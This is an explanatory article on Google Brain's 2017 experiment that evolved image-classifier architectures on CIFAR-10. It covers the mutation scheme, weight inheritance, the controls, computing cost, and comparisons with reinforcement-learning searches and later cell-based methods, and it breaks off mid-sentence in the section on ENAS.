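# Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers: Google Brain's 2017 experiment in automated network design

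## How the search worked, step by step

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which computers designed neural networks for recognising images through random variation and selection. Most of the eight authors worked at Google Brain, an AI research lab within Google. The search began with networks too simple to be useful. In less than eleven days, it produced one that classified 94.6% of the test images correctly, about as well as networks that people had designed and published in the year before.

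A neural network turns an input (here the pixel values of an image) into an output (here a guess at what the image shows). The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and sums the results. Training sets these weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent. This procedure compares the network's guesses with the right answers on a small batch of images, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Image networks rely heavily on convolutions, layers that slide small learned filters over the image to detect local patterns such as edges. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and these maps are called the layer's channels.

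A network's architecture is which layers it has, their sizes and how they connect. Training does not change it. Kenneth Stanley, who has worked on evolved networks since the late 1990s, explained in *Neuroevolution*, a 2017 O'Reilly essay, that gradient descent can only optimize the connections a network already has, and that these are generally chosen by a human researcher with some experience of what works.

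That researcher had about 10 billion candidates to choose from for a typical 10-layer network, by the estimate Le and Zoph give in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (2017). Finding out how good a candidate is means training it, which often took weeks on a single graphics processor, according to the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2025). Much of the progress came from graduate students who tried out configurations on a hunch, a method jokingly known in the field as "graduate student descent".

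The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Real and colleagues trained their networks on 45,000 of the training images and compared them on the other 5,000, the validation set. They used the 10,000 test images only to report results. A search that compares thousands of networks on the same 5,000 images will tend to pick some that happen to suit those images, so the winner's validation score is likely to overstate its accuracy.

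### Earlier attempts to evolve networks

Neuro-evolution, the breeding of neural networks by mutation and selection, goes back to the 1980s. The early algorithms evolved only the weights, and researchers designed the architecture themselves. During the 1990s several groups began to evolve the architecture too. In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* introduced NEAT, which became the most popular method.

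NEAT starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations then add one connection or one neuron at a time. An addition usually lowers a network's score at first, because the weights have had no time to adjust, and ordinary competition would eliminate the network at once. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore sorted the population into species of similar networks and let each network compete mainly within its own species. NEAT tried 3,600 networks on average before finding one that could balance two poles on a moving cart. A version without species, which had to start from random layouts, took about seven times as many and failed in a quarter of its runs.

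The networks that solved the task had at most four neurons between input and output. NEAT's genetic code lists every connection separately, which Stanley wrote in the O'Reilly essay becomes unwieldy beyond several hundred connections. A successor, HyperNEAT, generates connections from a compressed pattern. It reached millions of connections and was used for tasks such as controlling robot gaits. In image recognition, however, evolved networks had got about as far as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits much easier to classify than the images in CIFAR-10. According to Real and colleagues, deep learning researchers generally thought evolution could not match hand-designed networks.

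### The loop

Each run started with 1,000 copies of the same network, which had a single layer and no convolutions. Each trained network is an individual, and the individuals alive at a given time form the population. An individual's fitness is its accuracy on the validation set. The work fell to 250 computers, the workers, and every worker repeated the same routine:

1. Draw two individuals at random and compare their fitness.
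2. Remove the less accurate one from the population.
3. Copy the more accurate one and apply a random mutation to the copy.
4. Train the copy for 25,600 steps, with 50 images in each step.
5. Measure the copy's accuracy on the validation set and add it to the population, where it can become a parent in turn.

The training in step 4 makes about 28 passes over the 45,000 training images, for a total of 1.28 million image presentations. The parent stays in the population alongside its child. Each cycle removes one network and adds another, which keeps the population near 1,000. Workers occasionally skip a removal or a reproduction to correct any drift in its size.

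This way of choosing parents is called tournament selection. Comparing only two networks at a time favors better networks fairly weakly. A network that is better than 30% of the others wins 30% of its comparisons, so a mediocre network can reproduce before it is removed, and the population keeps some variety.

Pairwise contests also suited the hardware. Training took from a few seconds for a small network to hours for a large one. Many evolutionary algorithms score the whole population before breeding the next generation, which would have left most of the 250 machines idle while the slowest finished. A pairwise contest needs only two scores, so a worker could start on another child as soon as it finished one.

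The workers did not communicate with each other. They shared a file system in which each individual had its own directory, whose name recorded whether the individual was alive, dead or in training. A worker killed an individual by renaming its directory, an operation that either happens completely or not at all. When two workers interfered with each other over an individual, the affected worker gave up and tried again.

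In one run, the best network had an ancestor from the first hour that classified 22.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later ancestors reached 85.3% after 28 hours and 91.8% after 70 hours. The last few percentage points took until hour 256.

### The encoding and the eleven mutations

To mutate an architecture, a program needs a description it can edit. Real and colleagues used a graph, which they called the DNA. The points of the graph represent the data at successive stages, as blocks of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each line between points represents either a convolution with its own settings or an identity connection, which passes the numbers on unchanged. At a point, the network may also apply batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a common range, and then a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative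 numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, two convolutions in a row can compute only what a single linear operation could. The DNA also contains the learning rate, which starts at 0.1 and sets how far each training step shifts the weights.

A skip connection, which carries a layer's output past one or more later layers, can bring together blocks of different sizes. When it does, the program matches the block from the skip connection to the one from the main route by copying neighbouring values and cutting surplus channels or padding missing ones. Skip connections can therefore join any two layers.

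For each child, the worker picks one of eleven mutations at random:

| Group | Mutation | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Alter learning rate | Draws a new value around the old one |
| Training | Identity | Changes nothing, so the network simply trains for longer |
| Training | Reset weights | Starts the training again from random weights |
| Convolutions | Insert convolution | Adds a layer with 3×3 filters and as many channels as its input, with or without batch normalisation and a ReLU |
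| Convolutions | Remove convolution | Deletes a convolution |
| Convolutions | Insert one-to-one | Adds an identity connection in the way that a new convolution would go in |
| Channels | Alter number of channels | Draws a value between half and twice the old one |
| Filter size and stride | Filter size | Changes the height or the width of the filters, to odd values only |
| Filter size and stride | Alter stride | Changes how far the filter moves at each step, to powers of two only |
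| Skip connections | Add skip | Links two random layers |
| Skip connections | Remove skip | Deletes a random skip connection |

The authors did not tune the probabilities of these mutations. They also set no upper limit on the number of layers or any other setting, apart from what the hardware could hold. A convolution could end up with 17 or 23 channels, where a human designer would probably have picked a round number. The program stored whole-number settings as decimals so that several small changes could add up instead of being rounded away.

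Some of the resulting networks look odd. A few convolutions follow one another with no nonlinear step between them, which is redundant, and others have two or more batch-normalisation and ReLU pairs in a row. The search often tested skip connections and frequently discarded them.

Each mutation is small and resembles a change that a human designer might make to improve a network. *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (Real, 2018) explains why the mutations are small. If a single mutation could turn a starting network into Inception-ResNet, a strong network designed by people, the search would "find" an excellent answer, but only because the researchers had written it into the mutation. A good starting network would similarly have made success easier. Because the mutations were small and the starting networks were poor, most of the credit for the layout goes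 to the search, although people had invented the convolutions and other parts it combined.

### Weight inheritance

Twenty-eight passes over the training images are too few to train a large network fully, but fully training every candidate would have made the search far too slow. The authors therefore let each child keep its parent's weights wherever possible. A layer inherits its weights if the parent has a layer with the same identifier and shape. The authors chose this over ranking partly trained networks and retraining the winner at the end, because retraining often requires more tuning by hand and they wanted the search to produce a finished network.

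Training then accumulates from one generation to the next. If 20 mutations in a row leave a layer unchanged, that layer has had about 570 passes over the data, though no worker ran more than 28 at a time. This is why the list includes an identity mutation, which would otherwise be pointless. Researchers normally lower the learning rate in stages during training. Here, changes to the learning rate also accumulate, so successive mutations can give a lineage its own schedule. A run without weight inheritance ended with lower accuracy.

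How many of its parent's weights a child inherits depends on the mutation. For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters, 8 input channels and 10 output channels has 3 × 3 × 8 × 10 = 720 weights. A channel mutation replaces the 10 with a random value between 5 and 20. If the new value is 15, the layer needs 3 × 3 × 8 × 15 = 1,080 weights. The parent's weights no longer match the layer's shape, so the child starts this layer from random weights.

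The later layers change as well, because the DNA stores a convolution's output channels as a multiple of its input channels. In this example the third convolution doubles whatever it receives:

| Layer | Parent | Child | Child's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 → 8 channels, 216 weights | 3 → 8 channels, 216 weights | Inherited |
| Convolution 2 | 8 → 10 channels, 720 weights | 8 → 15 channels, 1,080 weights | New |
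| Convolution 3 | 10 → 20 channels, 1,800 weights | 15 → 30 channels, 4,050 weights | New |
| Output layer | 20 channels → 10 scores, 200 weights | 30 channels → 10 scores, 300 weights | New |

The child keeps 216 of its parent's 2,936 weights, or about 7%. If the worker had instead widened the second convolution's filters from 3×3 to 3×5, the channel numbers would have stayed the same, and the child would have lost only that layer's 720 weights and kept the other 2,216. Channel changes near the input therefore lose the most weights, since everything after them has to be retrained.

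### How the search gets stuck, and what helps

Real and colleagues found that populations improved until they levelled off, some lower than others. They interpret these plateaus as local optima, where every small change makes the architecture worse, even though a much better one may be several changes away.

Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers illustrates the effect of population size with a "super-fit" individual, a network that any single architectural mutation would make worse, although some sequence of mutations would improve it. In a population of two, this network wins its first contest, the other network dies, and a mutated child takes the empty place. The child is worse than its parent, so it loses the next contest and is replaced by another inferior child. (A child that differs only in its learning rate or amount of training may win, but its architecture is the same.) No inferior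 child survives long enough to reproduce, so the two successive mutations needed for an improvement cannot happen. In a population of 1,000, an inferior child will often be compared with a network even worse than itself. It then wins and reproduces, which allows a second mutation.

The authors call this a rough argument, but their experiments are consistent with it. They varied the population size between 2 and 1,000, with five full runs of equal duration at each size, and larger populations reached higher accuracy. Populations of two sometimes stalled at very low accuracy. Training each individual for longer also helped, in a comparison of 256, 2,560 and 25,600 steps. With longer training, a lineage needs fewer identity mutations to reach a given level, so more of its mutations can change the architecture.

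They also tried to free populations that were stuck. To produce such populations with little compute, they used fewer individuals and only 2,560 training steps. One remedy was to apply five mutations at once for a while, so that a child could get past the inferior networks closest to its parent. Of 10 stuck populations, 8 escaped. The method uses a lot of compute, presumably because most children with five random changes are worse than their parents and the workers still have to train them.

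Real and colleagues also tried three ways of mixing two parents, which might have helped the search reach distant architectures, but none improved the results. In the first, a child took its structure from one parent and its mutation probabilities from the other. The second combined the trained weights of both parents, and the third joined two architectures side by side into one wide network.

The other remedy that worked was resetting all the weights in the population, which addresses a side effect of weight inheritance. Fitness reflects both an architecture and all the training its weights have received. For example, a mediocre architecture might score 90% after 15 generations of training. A mutation gives one of its children more channels, and with equal training the child would reach 92%. But the child has lost most of its weights and scores only 88% after 28 passes. If it meets one of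 its well-trained relatives, it loses and the worker deletes it. NEAT's species gave new structure some protection against this. The 2017 search's only comparable protection was the training each child received before its first contest.

After a reset, every network starts again from random weights, and the old lineages lose their lead. In one example, a population of 50 escaped its plateau after three successive resets. Across 10 experiments, the gain from resetting was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, a reset discards all the training done so far, and for some time afterwards selection probably favours architectures that learn quickly, which may not be the ones that end up most accurate.

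In Google Brain's next evolutionary search, in 2018, every network trained from scratch instead of inheriting its parent's weights, and the workers removed the oldest network rather than the worst. Real suggested that under these rules an architecture cannot survive on one lucky training run, because its descendants have to do well each time they retrain.

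## Judging the result: accuracy, controls and computing cost

Because the search relies on random mutations, one good result could be luck, so Real and colleagues ran the full experiment on CIFAR-10 five times. The best network from each run classified 94.1% of the test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The 94.6% in the abstract is the test accuracy of the network with the highest validation accuracy across the five runs. Someone who repeats the search once should therefore expect about 94.1%.

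"Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers" used validation accuracy for every choice, both within a run and between runs, so selection did not inflate the 94.6% test accuracy as it did the winner's validation score. Validation and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 across the five runs, which suggests that choosing a run by validation accuracy works, though five runs is a small sample. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 94.6% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two networks could therefore easily be chance, but a gap of more than a full point is very unlikely to be.

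Real and colleagues also combined several evolved networks into an ensemble, which classifies each image by pooling their predictions, and it reached 95.6% accuracy. The ensemble takes little extra computation to build because an evolutionary search already produces many trained networks. However, it runs several networks on every image, and hand-designed networks also improve when combined, so it is fairer to compare a single hand-designed network with a single evolved one, which reached 94.6%.

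### One run by the clock

The lineage described earlier, from one of the runs, improved at these rates:

| Hours since the start | Test accuracy | Points gained per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.6% | – |
| 28.1 | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| 70.2 | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| 256.2 | 94.6% | 0.015 |

Progress slowed by a factor of ten or more from each interval to the next, and the last 2.8 points took almost three quarters of the time. Some of the late gain may have come from longer training at lower learning rates, since children inherit their parents' weights. Accuracy alone is not enough to separate this effect from improvements in the architecture.

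The networks are surprisingly simple. They consist mainly of a single chain of convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLUs, and most have no skip connections, which the best hand-designed networks of the time relied on heavily.

### How competitive was it?

Real and colleagues called their results "competitive" with modern hand-designed networks, and three of those networks make a useful test of that claim. ResNet, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), has a skip connection around every two convolutions, and the version in the comparison is 110 layers deep. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) used fewer layers and more channels. Its Wide ResNet 28-10 has 28 convolutions and ten times as many channels as the original design. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, which is divided into blocks.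 Each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block.

The accuracies below are the ones in the 2017 comparison. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.7 million | 93.4% | Mean of five trainings |
| Evolved network | 5.4 million | 94.6% | Best of five searches, by validation accuracy |
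| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 36.5 million | 96.0% | Median of five trainings |
| DenseNet | 25.6 million | 96.7% | One evaluation |

The last column matters most for ResNet, where comparing means reduces evolution's lead from 1.2 points to 0.7 (94.1% against 93.4%). The DenseNet figure is slightly too high, as Huang and colleagues report an error of 3.46% (96.5% accuracy).

Out of 10,000 test images, the evolved network misclassified about 540, Wide ResNet about 400 and DenseNet about 350. Small differences in method account for some of the gap. Huang and colleagues trained their final networks on all 50,000 training images, while the evolved networks learned from 45,000. Zagoruyko and Komodakis published test errors for ten combinations of depth and width, and the Wide ResNet compared here, 28-10, had the lowest, so its error may be slightly understated because it was selected on the test images.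 Neither effect is likely to explain a gap of 1.4 percentage points or more.

The evolved network is much smaller than the two that beat it, but its size doesn't excuse the gap, because people had also designed small networks that did as well or better. Huang and colleagues list two ResNet variants with 1.7 million parameters and accuracies of 94.5% and 94.8%, which Real and colleagues left out of their comparison. A small DenseNet reached 95.5% with 0.8 million parameters, about a seventh of the evolved network's size. One of the smaller Wide ResNets reached 94.7% with 2.2 million.

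On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes, Real and colleagues ran the search once, without changing any settings. It produced a network with 40.4 million parameters that reached 77.0% accuracy. Wide ResNet 28-10 reached 80.8%, DenseNet 82.8%, and a 1,001-layer ResNet with a quarter of the evolved network's parameters 77.3%. The run still shows that Real and colleagues had not tuned the method so closely to CIFAR-10 that it failed elsewhere. The test is mild, though, because both datasets contain small colour photographs of everyday things. A single run also doesn't show how much the results would vary.

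Real and colleagues toned down their claim between the two versions of the paper. In the abstract of March 2017, which is still on Google's publication page, they wrote that they could evolve networks that "rival large, hand-designed architectures". In June, for publication at the machine-learning conference ICML, they wrote that the accuracies were "within the range of those published in the last year", and they added the figures to the abstract. The later wording is accurate, but the result is at the low end of that range. The 2016 networks that Huang and colleagues list have accuracies from 94.5% to 96.5%. The best evolved network is just inside that range, and the average run is just below it.

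Two later descriptions differ in the same way. In February 2018, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues) stated that evolved image classifiers had so far "remained inferior to human-crafted ones". A month later, Real called the 2017 networks "comparable to hand-designed models at the time". Both descriptions are correct if the first compares evolved networks with the best hand-designed ones and the second compares them with good hand-designed ones in general.

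### The better network that the search missed

Real and colleagues noted whether their mutations could have produced each hand-designed network in their comparison, and they marked Wide ResNet 28-10 as reachable. The search space therefore contained a network at least 1.4 points more accurate than the best one found in any of the five runs.

To reach this network from a single layer without convolutions, a lineage would have to gain 25 convolutions in its main chain and 12 skip connections around successive pairs of them, then widen the layers several times. People can design such a network easily by designing one block and repeating it. None of the 2017 mutations could copy a block, so the search would have had to assemble all twelve separately.

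Every intermediate network would also have to win enough comparisons to reproduce. Skip connections help most in very deep networks, so adding one to a shallow network probably gains little, which may be why the search discarded them so often. Widening a layer also loses inherited weights.

### What the controls can prove

To find out how much selection contributed, Real and colleagues ran the search without it. Workers chose at random which networks to copy and which to remove, and everything else stayed the same. With equal time and hardware, this random search reached 87.3% accuracy, 6.8 points below the average evolution run. That gap is 17 times the standard deviation between evolution runs, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

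But the control performed only 2 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total, about 450 times fewer than the 9 × 10¹⁹ of an average evolution run. "Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers" attributes this gap to the size of the networks. Without selection, nothing favours larger and more accurate networks, so the workers kept producing tiny ones. These train quickly, but each still takes a roughly constant amount of time to set up, which the FLOPs count leaves out. The researchers tried to reduce this overhead by avoiding unnecessary disk access, but setting up networks, preparing images and starting training steps still took too much time.

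The control shows that mutations alone, on this system and in this time, do not lead to 94% accuracy. It does not show whether evolution would beat random search with an equal number of operations, or how well random search would do among larger networks. In the evolution runs, selection moved the population towards bigger networks and also picked better layouts among networks of similar size. The control cannot separate these effects because it hardly ever tried a big network. If most of the benefit came from size, a simpler method, such as drawing random networks with 10 to 30 convolutions, might have achieved much of it.

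The 2018 experiment included a control closer to this, in which Real and colleagues drew each random architecture independently from the whole search space. They trained 20,000 networks with each method. Evolution again produced more accurate networks than random search, this time with a similar amount of computation per network. That supports the view that selection finds better layouts as well as bigger ones. However, the 2018 search space was much narrower, and people had fixed the overall structure of every network, so the result does not apply directly to the open-ended search of 2017.

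In another control, Real and colleagues turned off weight inheritance, so every child started training from random weights. This run reached 92.2% and used about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, as much as an average run with inheritance. Because the computation was equal, this is a cleaner comparison than the random control. They ran it only once, but its accuracy was 1.9 percentage points below the average with inheritance, a gap of almost five standard deviations.

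The comparison between runs with and without weight inheritance measures the accuracy of the finished networks and is a weaker test of their architectures. Without inheritance, no network trained for more than about 28 passes over the images, whereas Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained theirs for 200. The architectures from the run without inheritance may have been as good as the others but undertrained. Retraining the best networks from both kinds of run from scratch, for equally long, would settle this.

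### What it cost

Real and colleagues estimated the computation from the operations in each network. The cost of one individual is

Fₜ × Nₜ + Fᵥ × Nᵥ

where Fₜ is the number of floating-point operations needed to train on one batch of images and Nₜ is the number of training batches. Fᵥ and Nᵥ are the same quantities for measuring accuracy on the validation set. The cost of a run is the sum over all its individuals, including those that died early. Training makes up nearly all of it, since it processes 256 times as many images as validation does and also has to adjust the weights.

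An average CIFAR-10 run used 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and all five together used 4 × 10²⁰ (the figures are rounded). Reaching 94.6% accuracy took the larger amount, because the best run could be identified only after all five had finished. A single run reached 94.1% on average. The CIFAR-100 run used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly twice as much as a run on CIFAR-10.

"Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers" describes its FLOPs figure as a coarse estimate. The figure omits reading and writing files, preparing the images, building each network in software and copying data in memory. Some of this work takes as long for a small network as for a large one, so the estimate is least reliable for small networks. The figure of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs also excludes the controls, the experiments on population size and training length, and anything tried while developing the method.

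A second measure, machine time, includes the overhead. A run with 250 workers lasting 256.2 hours takes 250 × 256.2 ≈ 64,000 worker-hours, or 7.3 years for a single worker. Five runs of that length would take about 37 worker-years. Converting this into money would require knowing the hardware. The only first-hand description is Real's remark that the 2017 and 2018 experiments used "hundreds of GPUs/TPUs for days" (graphics processors and Google's own AI chips). It does not specify which type of chip the 2017 workers used.

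Dividing the FLOPs by the worker-hours gives about 400 billion counted operations per second for each worker in an average evolution run, and less than one billion in the random control. The control's workers must have spent almost all their time on overhead rather than useful arithmetic, as "Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers" says.

Judging by its layer sizes, Wide ResNet 28-10 needs roughly 30 billion operations to train on one image, so training it once, with 200 passes over 50,000 images, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. That is more than the whole random control used, and about one three-hundredth of an average evolution run. Designing the network by hand took more than this one training run, because Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained dozens of variants, many of them five times, and built on years of work by others. Still, a lab that only wanted an accurate classifier for CIFAR-10 in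 2017 could get a better one than evolution produced, with far less computation, by copying a published design.

The same estimate suggests another reason why the search did not reach Wide ResNet. Even the short training that each child received would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a network of that size. The entire computing budget of an average run would be enough to train only about 2,000 such children, or two for each place in the population. The search could therefore run for many generations only if most of its networks stayed much smaller.

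## Comparison with other methods of automated design

In November 2016, four months before the evolution paper came out, two groups published methods for designing image classifiers by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of choices, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. Both groups tested their methods on CIFAR-10. One group also worked at Google Brain, and Quoc Le co-wrote both its paper and the evolution paper.

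### Two searches that used reinforcement learning

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to design others. Their controller is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and receives each item as input for the next. For every layer of a new architecture, it picks a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters, each from a list of four values. It also picks the earlier layers that will feed into this one through skip connections. One round of the search has four steps:

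1. The controller assigns a probability to every option, and the program draws a batch of architectures from these probabilities.
2. The program trains each network from random weights, for 50 passes over the training images.
3. Each network earns a reward: its best validation accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights so that choices behind above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

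Cubing the accuracy increases the differences in reward between good networks. An improvement from 90% to 95% adds 0.13 to the reward, while one from 50% to 55% adds only 0.04.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot perform step 4, because accuracy does not change smoothly with a choice such as 24 or 36 filters. Zoph and Le used the REINFORCE rule, which shifts the controller's weights in the direction

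(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ) × (Rₖ − b)

where m is the number of networks in the batch, aₜ is the t-th choice made for network k, and P(aₜ) is the probability that the controller gave this choice after the earlier ones. Rₖ is the network's reward and b is a moving average of past rewards. The term ∇ log P(aₜ) is the change in the controller's weights that makes the choice more likely. If a network beats the average, all its choices become more likely, including the bad ones. Good choices stand out only over many networks, which is probably one reason why the search trained 12,800 of them, up to 800 at a time on as many graphics processors (GPUs).

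Evolution also uses only validation accuracy as feedback, but it stores its progress in a population of trained networks, whereas the reinforcement-learning controller stores progress in its own weights and designs every new network starting from the first layer.

After the search, Zoph and Le took the network with the best validation accuracy, tried several combinations of training settings in a small grid search, and trained the best version to the end. They ran the search with three sets of options. When the controller did not have to choose strides, it designed a 15-layer network that reached 94.5% test accuracy. When it did, it designed a 20-layer network that reached 94.0%. In the third version, they set the positions of two pooling layers by hand, which shrink the image by summarising small patches, and grouped the other layers into blocks of three. This gave a 39-layer network with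 95.5% accuracy. They then added 40 filters to each layer, which raised the accuracy to 96.4%.

*Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) used Q-learning, which needs no controller network. The program keeps a table that estimates how accurate a network will be if a given layer is added at a given point. It builds a network by repeatedly adding the layer with the highest estimate or, sometimes, a random one. Then it trains the network for 20 passes through the training data and updates the estimates. The first 1,500 networks were entirely random, and over the next 1,200 the share of random choices fell from 90% to 10%.

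The table accounts for the position and type of the latest layer but ignores most of the layers before it. Baker and colleagues assumed that a layer that works well in one network will also work well in another. Their search took eight to ten days on 10 GPUs. They then tuned the training settings and retrained the top networks for much longer, and the best one reached 93.1% accuracy.

### Why the accuracies do not rank the algorithms

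| Search | Starting point | Main constraints | Work after the search | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Baker and colleagues) | Random networks | Short lists of values, at most 18 layers, no skip connections | Tune training settings, retrain | 11.2 million | 93.1% |
| Controller, most similar search space (Zoph and Le) | 20 layers, 50% skip connections | Short lists of values, exactly 20 layers | Small grid search, retrain | 2.5 million | 94.0% |
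| Controller, best network (Zoph and Le) | 39 layers, 50% skip connections, two pooling layers | Short lists of values, exactly 39 layers, fixed pooling positions | Add filters, small grid search, retrain | 37.4 million | 96.4% |
| Evolution (Real and colleagues) | One layer, no convolutions | Strides in powers of two, odd filter sizes | None | 5.4 million | 94.6% |

The starting points given here for the controller come from Real and colleagues. Zoph and Le describe a schedule that began at 6 layers and added two after every 1,600 networks, which gives 20 layers for the last of the 12,800. In both accounts, people set the depth, whereas evolution and Q-learning could vary it.

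Real and colleagues warned that such comparisons are difficult because the search spaces and starting points differ so much. In Zoph and Le's results, the same algorithm's accuracy ranged from 94.0% to 95.5% depending on which choices people left to the controller. This 1.5-point range is more than twice evolution's 0.6-point lead over the 20-layer network. The controller did worse when it also had to choose strides, which Zoph and Le attributed to the larger search space. A method that starts with fewer restrictions may therefore score lower even if its algorithm is just as good.

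Zoph and Le added filters to their 39-layer network by hand after the search, which raised its accuracy by 0.8 points and its parameter count from 7.1 to 37.4 million. They report one result for each version of their search, so evolution's average accuracy of 94.1% is a fairer comparison than its best run. That average is practically the same as the 94.0% of their 20-layer network.

The methods also used very different amounts of computation. Baker and colleagues used 80 to 100 GPU-days for their Q-learning search. The 2016 controller search took about four weeks, according to the follow-up paper, which on 800 GPUs would be roughly 22,000 GPU-days. One evolution run took about 2,700 worker-days on unspecified chips. The published accuracies don't show whether Q-learning would have found better networks with 30 times as much computation or was held back by its search space, which had no skip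 connections.

### How much people supplied

Evolution had by far the simplest starting point of these searches, but it still relied on a great deal of earlier human work. Real acknowledged in his 2018 blog post that "a good amount of expert knowledge went into the building blocks", and compared the search to building a house with high-quality bricks. The building blocks supplied to the search included convolutions, which researchers had spent decades developing, and ReLUs and batch normalisation, which had made deep networks much easier to train.

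The mutations also contained expert knowledge. A single mutation could add a convolution, batch normalisation and a ReLU, so evolution did not have to discover that these three belong together. Real and colleagues also chose the training recipe, except for the learning rate and the length of training. Their choices included the batch size, the penalty on large weights, and the random shifts and flips that add variety to the training images. They took the shifts and flips from the ResNet paper.

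Real and colleagues correctly stressed that "no human participation is required once evolution starts". This sets their experiment apart from the two reinforcement-learning searches, in which people tuned and retrained the winners. But people still shaped the networks by deciding beforehand what the search could build. For example, no sequence of the eleven mutations could produce a new kind of layer.

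Which of the two matters more depends on the purpose. Real had in mind users who need a better model but have no time to become machine-learning experts. They benefit if the search runs without supervision, whoever invented the convolution. For someone who wants to know whether a computer can invent neural networks, the ready-made parts are a serious limitation. (A later Google project, AutoML-Zero, tried to do without them and started from basic mathematical operations.)

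### Repeated cells

The next searches fixed more of the design in advance. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, noticed that the best hand-designed networks repeat a small pattern many times, so they had the controller design only two small modules, called cells, and stacked copies of these in a fixed order. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves them. This set of possible designs became known as the NASNet search space.

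A cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs from the outputs of earlier cells and blocks, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. Zoph and colleagues gave it 13 operations to choose from, selected because they were common in the literature. People decided how many cells to stack and how many filters to use, so the search could test cells in small networks that needed little compute, and people could enlarge the networks later.

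The search took four days on 450 GPUs, down from four weeks on 800. The best network, NASNet-A, reached 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 3.3 million parameters. It was smaller and two percentage points more accurate than the best network from the 2017 evolution experiment. A version with more and wider cells also beat the best hand-designed networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An improvement to a NASNet cell appears throughout the network, whereas the 2017 search had to build every repetition separately.

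Real used the same analogy to explain the appeal of this approach, saying that fixing the large-scale structure rules out mistakes like putting a wall above the roof. The search space is still enormous. In the eight-operation version that Google Brain used for its next evolutionary search, a single cell has (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 8⁵)², or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible configurations. Two cells give about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, though many of them describe equivalent networks. The biggest change was probably a higher share of good networks, since even a random cell now sits inside a sensible overall design.

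### A controlled comparison

In 2018, Real and colleagues applied evolution to this space and called the resulting networks AmoebaNets. Their algorithm starts with 100 random networks from the space. In each cycle, it draws 25 networks from the population, copies the most accurate one and mutates the copy. A mutation either reconnects one input within a cell or replaces one operation. The algorithm trains every network from scratch and removes the oldest network from the population rather than the least accurate.

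Real and colleagues compared removing the oldest network with removing the worst in small experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space. Removing the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy in four of them. They also ran a simulation without neural networks, in which the only difficulty was random noise in the scores. In the simulation, the advantage of removing the oldest grew with the size of the problem, which fits Real's explanation about lucky training runs.

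The main experiment compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, using the same search space and the same code to build and train networks for all three. Each method had five runs of 20,000 networks, and each run took about seven days on 450 GPUs, for a total of some 47,000 GPU-days. Before these runs, the researchers tuned evolution with five settings and reinforcement learning with eight.

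Evolution improved faster at first and reached half of its final accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, and both had beaten random search. After enlargement, the evolved networks needed fewer operations than those from reinforcement learning.

The evolved network with the highest validation accuracy, AmoebaNet-A, reached 96.66% accuracy (standard deviation 0.06 points) on the CIFAR-10 test set with 3.2 million parameters. NASNet-A had reached 96.59%, a difference of about seven images in 10,000, which is too small to matter. An enlarged AmoebaNet-A classified 83.9% of ImageNet images correctly with its top prediction and was the first evolved classifier to surpass hand-designed ones on that dataset.

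In further tests with small networks, evolution matched or beat reinforcement learning on every combination of dataset and search space, and its lead was clearest in the largest space. This is some evidence that the choice of search algorithm matters more in larger search spaces.

### The challenge from random search

These searches took a lot of computation because every candidate had to be trained separately. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids this by treating all candidates as parts of one large graph with a common set of weights and using only the relevant part to test each candidate. Children in the 2017 experiment inherited weights from one parent, whereas every candidate in ENAS shares weights with all the others. An ENAS search took about half a GPU-day, compared with thousands of GPU-days for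 the earlier searches.

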